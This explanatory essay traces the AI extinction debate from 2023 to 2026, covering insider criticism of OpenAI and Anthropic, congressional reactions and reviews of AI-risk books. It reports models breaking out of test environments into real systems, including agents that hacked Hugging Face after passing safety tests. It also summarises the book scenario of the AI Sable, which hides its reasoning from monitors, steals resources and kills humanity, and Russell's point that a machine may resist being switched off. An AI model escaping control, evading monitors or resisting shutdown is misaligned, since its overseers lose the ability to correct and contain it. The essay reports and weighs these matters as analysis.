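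Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, complained that the summit's idea of safety centred on dangers hundreds of years away and left out people already denied state benefits or asylum because of faulty software. The criticism about present harms had some merit, but many of those who gave the warnings expected the dangers sooner. Yudkowsky thought that a laboratory might soon cross the critical threshold.

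### Paris, China and economic growth

Government attention had helped make human extinction a news subject, but it soon moved elsewhere. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at an apparently low cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell steeply. The same month, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety. Competition with China gave reporters new developments to cover every day, with money at stake.

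At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron promoted 109 billion euros of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned them against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later, and in July the White House published a plan for winning the AI race.

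Concern about extinction fell in American polls by late 2024 but recovered during 2025. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that the public, like the summits, had lost interest. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that "collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world," which describes the summits better than public opinion. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter, although the counts also depend on how widely campaigners advertised each text.

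The subject reached a mass audience again in September 2026, when a post by Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) found little new in the argument, but said that the post had reached more people and that the public was more willing to listen.

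## How did insiders come to accuse AI companies of recklessness?

The best-known warnings of 2023 were about AI itself. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers, but he said the company had acted responsibly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By the summer of 2024, former OpenAI employees were accusing the company of being careless with a technology it admitted was dangerous.

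To judge whether an AI company is reckless, people need evidence of what its managers knew and promised, and what they then did. They don't need such evidence to argue that superintelligence would be hard to control. Much of what the public has learned about managers' knowledge and actions comes from insider accounts, meaning testimony from a company's current or former employees or board members.

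### Two departures in 2020

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and wrote so fluently that readers could mistake the output for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She replied with conditions for staying and said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

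Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 the company fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led a team with Gebru and co-written the paper, and accused her of copying confidential files.

Timnit Gebru's supporters objected to Google's conduct because they believed it had suppressed unwelcome research on its own products. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper in dispute, was about immediate risks. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell later criticised the 2023 pause letter for focusing on imaginary minds, so they were not early members of the movement that accused OpenAI of gambling with human survival.

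That movement had more in common with the departure of Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, also in December 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. They made no public accusation against OpenAI, but according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible company ever since. The founders' departure is some evidence that they distrusted OpenAI's direction, but they also had a commercial interest in presenting Anthropic as more responsible.

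Technology journalist Casey Newton described a pattern in such disputes in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* in June 2024. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, prioritizes their work for a while, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows. Some of these employees speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton had seen versions of this at Meta, Google and Twitter, and thought OpenAI was the next case.

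### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They could do this without asking investors because the company's non-profit board controlled its for-profit business. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

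The directors' silence left them with little support. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unless Altman returned. Sutskever himself signed their letter. Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and most of the old board left.

The signatories of the employees' letter had reasons to sign other than trust in Altman, so the letter is weaker evidence of that trust than it looks. Platformer noted that their equity would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI went on behaving like an ordinary startup. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later described pressure to do so. The blogger thezvi concluded in *OpenAI #8* that nobody could tell how many signatories had meant what they signed.

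According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Many people had assumed that the board acted because it thought he was moving too fast on something dangerous.

Toner gave her side on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited the review in response and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues.

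Toner's account and the review can be reconciled, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he told them about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. On this reading, the board crisis is better evidence of poor candour than of recklessness.

Sutskever gave his version in October 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A co-founder who was then on the board, he had written a 52-page memo for the other directors that alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He acknowledged that he had relied on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, for much of the material, and that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

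OpenAI's directors had used their strongest power when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated within a week. In May 2024, two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from current and former AI company employees, made the same argument in June.

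### Resignations and silence at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024.

When Sutskever left, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved Leike's team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

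Leike's criticism was more specific than most because it concerned a promise of computing power, which a company either keeps or breaks. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the same team, said that OpenAI broke the promise. thezvi thought the promise mattered even more because OpenAI had used it to recruit people.

The same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox explained why so few other former employees had spoken out. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was most of what they owned.

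Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. OpenAI said it had never done so and never would, and told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. thezvi objected that a promise not to enforce a contract is weaker than cancelling it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April and refused to sign. The paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his equity after 60 days. The *New York Times* put its value at about $1.7 million, most of what his family had. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company let him leave without signing.

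He left because OpenAI had not changed as he had hoped. He had joined believing that it would put much more into safety research as its systems improved. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman seemed to agree, but little happened.

The agreements probably did more damage to OpenAI's reputation than any single resignation. Vox had published the documents, so the public did not have to rely on a former employee's account. The agreements also gave people another possible reason why earlier employees had left without complaint. Before May 2024, someone could reasonably think those employees had nothing to complain about.

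### Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against theft, especially by the Chinese government, were too weak. He said he sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI had dismissed him that April for leaking.

According to Aschenbrenner, the supposed leak was a safety document that he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2027 or 2028, a date he said was already public. He said someone told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo. He lost equity worth close to a million dollars because he refused to sign the exit papers.

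thezvi found the story damning if it was true and complete, but warned readers that they had only one side of it. OpenAI gave the other side in July, when it told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's records. The memo also concerned theft by a foreign state, which a person can take seriously without believing that AI might escape human control.

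### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about these risks that the public doesn't, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

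They asked the companies for four commitments. A company would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding money an employee had earned. It would set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And it would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

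Only the last of these drew serious objections. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called it "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff release secrets on their own judgment, and some of those secrets could be dangerous in themselves. He also feared it would damage the trust that had for years let employees talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated these objections by accepting that employees should first use a proper internal process if one existed. But the letter did not make clear who would decide that the process had failed.

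The *New York Times* ran columnist Kevin Roose's story under the headline "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance". The letter does not contain the word "reckless", which came from Kokotajlo, who told Roose that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. Many readers came to see the letter as an accusation against OpenAI, though it was about employees' rights at every AI company.

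At least one of the letter's thirteen signatories was not reporting reckless conduct. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply and the missing details

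OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The hotline partly met the letter's second request, but the letter had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and independent experts, because employees may not trust a company to investigate itself.

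An OpenAI spokesperson gave a fuller defence in Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*, saying that the company agreed governments should regulate AI and had asked for this itself. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI did not release technology until the necessary safeguards were in place, and that the 92% of Fortune 500 companies using its products would not do so if they were unsafe. The last argument does not address the insiders' complaint, because a bank that knows a chatbot gives its staff reliable answers still cannot tell whether OpenAI could control a far more powerful system in three years' time.

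Newton objected in Platformer that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the *New York Times*. It concerned Microsoft, which some employees suspected of adding an updated GPT-4 to Bing before anyone had tested it properly. The company denied this at the time. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. But he complained that people who sign open letters about AI risk fail to connect their general fears to specific products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like.

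The signatories' main complaint was that they could not say more. This may well be true, but someone with nothing to reveal could make the same complaint. Readers had to guess which was the case, and Newton expected their guesses to depend on what they already thought about AI. He still supported the signatories' main request because he thought employees who see risks should be able to describe them.

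Kokotajlo also told the *New York Times* that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The figure made the story more alarming, but it was his own estimate, not something he had observed at OpenAI. His complaint about contracts and broken promises did not depend on it.

### More departures and the OpenAI Files

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left, reducing their number from around 30 to about 16. He thought they had given up one by one rather than left in a coordinated protest.

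The number is an estimate by a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, and it depends on whom he counted as safety staff. Some may have left for better offers or to found companies, as is common in a booming industry. But OpenAI was growing quickly, and a company that says its main task will soon be to control superintelligence would normally add people to that work.

The accusation reached the US Senate in September 2024, when four witnesses testified before a subcommittee. William Saunders, who had signed the June letter, said that he and others who had resigned doubted OpenAI would be ready in time for the systems it was building. Toner and Mitchell also testified. People who had left Google over bias and OpenAI over safety now agreed that the companies needed outside supervision, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

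On 18 June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the *OpenAI Files*, a website that gathered the complaints. It covered OpenAI's plan to loosen the non-profit's limits on investors' profits, claims of rushed safety testing, Altman's outside investments and former colleagues' doubts about his honesty. The groups said they had taken no money or help from OpenAI's competitors.

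Most of the website's material was already public, but the site made it much easier for a reporter to see that similar complaints had come up over several years, which no single resignation could show. Its length can mislead readers, because many entries trace back to the same few people and the same week in November 2023.

Insiders also criticized companies other than OpenAI. In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called Musk's company xAI "reckless" for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing any account of its safety tests. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published one.

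### How far to trust an insider

Insiders persuade people mainly because they have seen things that outsiders have not. They use models before the public does, read internal messages and know how often their companies put a deadline ahead of a test. The founders of a campaign group can know as much about the theory of AI risk as anyone at OpenAI, but they could not have known whether Leike's team got its computing power.

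Insiders' sacrifices are also evidence of their sincerity. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, which suggests that he was sincere and not seeking money. Such a sacrifice is weaker evidence that an insider is right, because a sincere person can still misjudge a company.

The insiders' agreement is less persuasive because they were often not independent of one another. Many of the people who left OpenAI had worked on the same small teams, shared friends and read the same writers on existential risk. They had joined safety teams because they already thought AI was dangerous, so it is unsurprising that they found the company's precautions too weak. Their agreement is stronger evidence when it concerns a particular fact, such as the contracts or the promised computing power.

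Insiders who publicly criticize their companies are also an unusual group. People who are content with a company's precautions rarely resign over them, and thezvi, though very sympathetic to the signatories, noted that they were a small percentage of OpenAI's current and former employees. But others who share their concerns may stay silent, because current employees have salaries and equity to protect, and until 2024 the company could threaten those who left. The obvious way to find out how common these views are would be to survey a random sample of an AI company's staff, with anonymity guaranteed, and publish the result, but nobody has done this.

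Rivalry between AI companies makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether insiders criticize a company on principle or for competitive advantage. Companies that compete for the same engineers and investors gain when a rival looks careless. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case against the company, even though he ran a competitor. They may simply have agreed with his argument that the non-profit should keep control.

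Insiders' predictions are the hardest part of their testimony to assess. An insider who reports that the company skipped a test can sometimes produce an email to prove it. But the belief that the company will lose control of its systems within five years is a forecast, and working there only partly qualifies someone to make it.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon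 Valley* that the first post had passed 150 million views within two days.

Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse the company of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. Coxon also thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

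Leike and Kokotajlo had accused OpenAI of falling short of its own promises, whereas Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. If he was right, better managers would not be enough to solve the problem.

He came closer to giving such evidence in October, when he testified to the New York City Council about how the companies worked day to day. AI wrote most of their code, he said, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that he also said he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to automate his own job.

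Coxon's resignation stood out because of the response from people who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks, the researcher who had criticised xAI, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, also saw a meaningful risk.

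The OpenAI employees who agreed with Kokotajlo in 2024 stayed anonymous, but two years later Hubinger and Marks gave their names while still working at Anthropic. That weakens the objection that only disgruntled former employees think this way, though both men worked on safety and so were more likely than most to be worried. They also supported Coxon's view of the danger more than his view of their employer, since Hubinger's praise for Anthropic's efforts is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was not acting responsibly.

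VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, wrote that such vague warnings were impossible to check, but that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Both points are fair, but by then the public had more evidence than in 2024. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Kokotajlo told the New York council that the OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had earned reasonable-looking scores on their safety tests, and that OpenAI took days to discover the break-in. Critics could now connect their fears to particular events, as Newton had asked them to do.

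### Congress responds, and so do the critics

Four days before Coxon resigned, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described American lawmakers as busy with other things. Within days of Coxon's posts, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems and a special committee on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

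Party leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

People familiar with talks between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the senators' bipartisan safety bill (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). By 15 September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At the end of the month, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee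 chaired by Hawley. He said he had left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

Coxon was only partly responsible for this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence before he resigned, and the summer's break-ins had given lawmakers a reason to act. He probably made it harder for them to put the subject off.

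Critics responded within days. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Musk wrote that someone had long been preparing a "psy op", a campaign of psychological manipulation, and that Coxon's post had set it off. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". In *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), the researcher Parker Thayer alleged that the campaigners who spread Coxon's posts shared funders with the AI companies, and asked whether it was a coincidence that Coxon had spoken out so close to the release of the Sanders bill.

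Critics usually argue that frightening talk raises a company's value and invites rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Coxon answered the first part of this argument in his interview with Mills. He had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but telling 150 million people that the company was gambling with their lives was unlikely to promote it.

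Thayer's point about timing is weak, because the break-ins can explain why a researcher and two politicians acted in the same fortnight without coordinating. Musk had his own interest in the matter, since he owns a company that competes with both of the companies Coxon accused. His dismissal is also hard to reconcile with his past, since he helped found OpenAI out of fear of AI and signed the pause letter in 2023.

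## Which books and forecasts made the case, and how were they received?

Coxon's few short posts drew more than 150 million views but left little room to explain the reasoning behind their claims. Readers could find that reasoning in books and in two long forecasts that former OpenAI employees published online for free.

The authors disagreed about what readers should fear. Some argued that people could lose control of AI, others reported on how AI companies behaved, and several argued that the alarm was a mistake. Someone who read only Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, for example, would probably finish it angry with the company and doubtful about the risk of extinction.

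### Books about losing control

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that AI is risky because engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. People can't list everything they care about, so a capable machine may sacrifice whatever they left out. It will also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because a machine told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. Russell wanted machines to be unsure what people want and to learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine would let someone switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. Poole reviewed the book in the *Spectator* alongside one about the online community that worries about superintelligence, and found Russell's more "nutritiously reasoned and orderly".

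Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, covered AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and considered AI the largest danger, at one in ten. The numbers were easy to quote, but they were his own judgments, not calculations.

Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. He worried that AI and synthetic biology would become so cheap that small groups could do enormous damage, and that governments would turn to mass surveillance to stop them. He regarded debates about superintelligence as a distraction, and the book could alarm readers without teaching them much about how a machine might escape control.

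Russell proposed a safer design for AI, Ord called for caution and more study, and Suleyman recommended audits, licences and treaties, but none of them wanted to end AI research.

### Books about the companies

Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) describes how large companies came to dominate AI. It opens in 2012 with Geoffrey Hinton auctioning a three-person company with no products. Google bought it for $44 million after bidding against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Metz reports quarrels over military contracts and bias, but the book is mainly about ambitious scientists. It came out before most people had heard of OpenAI.

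Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) is more critical. It follows Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who both set out to build AI for the good of humanity and tried to keep it from serving a single corporation. Neither could pay for all the computing power he needed, and Altman came to depend on Microsoft and Hassabis on Google. The book won the *Financial Times* award for business book of the year.

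Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, adds evidence about his dismissal in 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by a safety board shared with Microsoft. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. This is closer to evidence of recklessness than the directors' general complaint about candour, although a dispute over one review doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

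Hao's *Empire of AI*, published the same month, makes a broader accusation, comparing the leading AI companies to colonial empires. Hao writes that they take writers' and artists' work without permission, pay workers in Kenya very little to sort through disturbing text, and compete with people in Chile and Uruguay for water and power. In the book's account, a few executives in California decide what to build. Hao also criticizes the extinction story because it lets a company claim that, if a dangerous technology is coming anyway, that company should build it.

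Hao later corrected a passage that compared a planned data centre's water use with that of the surrounding Chilean town and overstated the ratio by a factor of at least a thousand. Her reporting on labour and on OpenAI's leadership doesn't depend on that figure. Her main charges concern who holds power and who bears the burden, so they would remain even if OpenAI proved that it could control superintelligence. People who tell pollsters they distrust AI companies may therefore include both those who accept Hao's case and those who fear extinction.

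### Books that disputed the alarm

*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that using the term "AI" for very different products confuses people. Chatbots had improved quickly, but software sold to predict which job applicant will do well, or which defendant will commit another crime, often performs little better than a simple rule. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would soon escape control. They thought society should strengthen defences, such as computer security, against harmful uses of AI instead of trying to restrict access to powerful systems.

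In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and Alex Hanna, who had worked on Google's AI ethics team, call "AI" a marketing term and describe chatbots as machines for producing likely text. They argue that people who promise paradise from superintelligence and people who warn of extinction both make the mistake of taking the sales talk about its power seriously. Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, makes a related argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He treats superintelligence as one of several fantasies, along with Mars colonies and eternal life, that let billionaires imagine escaping physical limits and ordinary politics.

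Later events weakened the claim that AI's progress was mostly hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers who ignored the companies' predictions because of a sceptical book would have been worse informed. But fast progress doesn't resolve concerns about inaccurate hiring programs or data workers' low pay, and it doesn't prove that AI will escape human control.

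### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, places it in a long line of books about catastrophe from AI, and thought that what set it apart was how drastic its remedy was. The argument expands on Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME and goes roughly like this:

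1. A company will build superintelligence unless someone prevents it. Several are trying, AI can speed up their research, and no law of physics stands in the way.
2. Engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out how it will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish behaves as if it wants to win.
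4. It will not want what its makers intended. Evolution favoured humans who had many children, but humans ended up craving ice cream and using contraception.
5. A superintelligence with almost any other goal would kill people as a side effect, for example by using up their oxygen or overheating the planet.
6. People could not stop it. They would be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.
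7. They would get only one attempt, because tests on a system too weak to kill everyone can't show how a stronger one will behave.

The middle of the book is a story about how this might happen. A company runs a new AI called Sable on all its chips to see if it can solve hard math problems. Sable learns to think in a way its monitors don't understand, puts its plans into the weaker version that the company sells to the public, and steals money to rent computers. It then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. People desperate for cures give Sable more and more computing power. Eventually it no longer needs them, and they die.

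To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty banning further progress in AI. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips. Collier's *More Was Possible* points out that owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring would be illegal, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, which could eventually let people build dangerous systems with few chips. As in the TIME article, bombing data centres would be the last resort, even against a country that threatened nuclear war. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades and weakly suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent.

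### What the reviewers objected to

Opinions of the book differed widely. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found its claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome it predicted. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*.

Some people recommended the book without accepting its conclusion. Alexander thought it was a good introduction for ordinary readers, though he put the chance of catastrophe below 25%. The endorsements page on the book's website, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes one from the retired general Jack Shanahan, who said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction. These endorsements are therefore better evidence that prominent people wanted the subject discussed than that they agreed with the book's title.

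Critics often complained that Yudkowsky and Soares were far too certain. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said that an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, and found only thought experiments and unexamined premises. Becker, reviewing the book in *The Atlantic*, called the two earnest but "just wrong". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. He still reviewed the book favourably in the *Guardian*, because someone with a record of false alarms can be right. This is a fair reason to read the argument, but a poor record is also a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence.

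Critics also attacked particular steps in the book's argument. Kraus objected that evolution is a weak guide to AI training, since no engineer was there to pause evolution, test the results and change course. Kelsey Piper, who had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, argued in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that the book relied on, but barely defended, the premise that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. Piper accepted that people could not outwit a hostile superintelligence, but was unsure whether companies could shape a superintelligence's goals. She still thought it outrageous that they were trying to build one.

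The researcher Gary Marcus doubted that the AI in the story would win. He thought its victory depended on many unlikely events, such as a secret weapon, successful blackmail and authorities who never notice, and that the odds of all of them happening were tiny. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thezvi replied that the AI prepares several plans at once and expects some to fail. If any one plan would be enough, the failure of another doesn't save humanity. This answers Marcus's argument about combined odds, but it doesn't show that any of the plans would succeed. Kraus noted that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could block several of them.

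The most important disagreement was over how suddenly AI would become dangerous. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, said the book assumed a rapid leap past human ability but gave the idea only two sentences in the introduction. If AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and will get more than one attempt. Alexander similarly complained that the book's story gave its AI, Sable, a newly invented technique that made it dangerous almost overnight. Yudkowsky said his arguments did not depend on a fast leap, and thezvi agreed, but the claim that humanity gets only one attempt is much harder to defend without one. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that there must be a first system strong enough to kill everyone, however gradually it arrives. The book leaves open whether lessons from weaker systems would still apply to that one.

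Kraus also thought the story portrayed the rest of the world as oblivious. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis. By then, break-ins by AI models had alarmed Congress, so the world was more alert than the story suggests. But AI development continued, as Yudkowsky and Soares had expected even if the public became alarmed.

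Some sympathetic readers found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* badly written. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called it vague and abstract; the reviewer had hoped for a clear account of how modern AI works. Other readers, including several who rejected the book's conclusion, liked its parables and plain language.

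### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He predicted, mainly by extending existing trends, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies were using more computing power to train each new model, and better methods were making that power more efficient. He estimated that computing power and efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined increase of roughly tenfold. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high school student, and expected another jump of that size in the next four years. He argued that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in about a year.

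Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal the technology or build superintelligence first, and he wanted American companies to guard their secrets much better. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development eventually, as it had with the atomic bomb. He did not ask for a halt, and a reader who accepted his dates could reasonably conclude that the United States should go faster.

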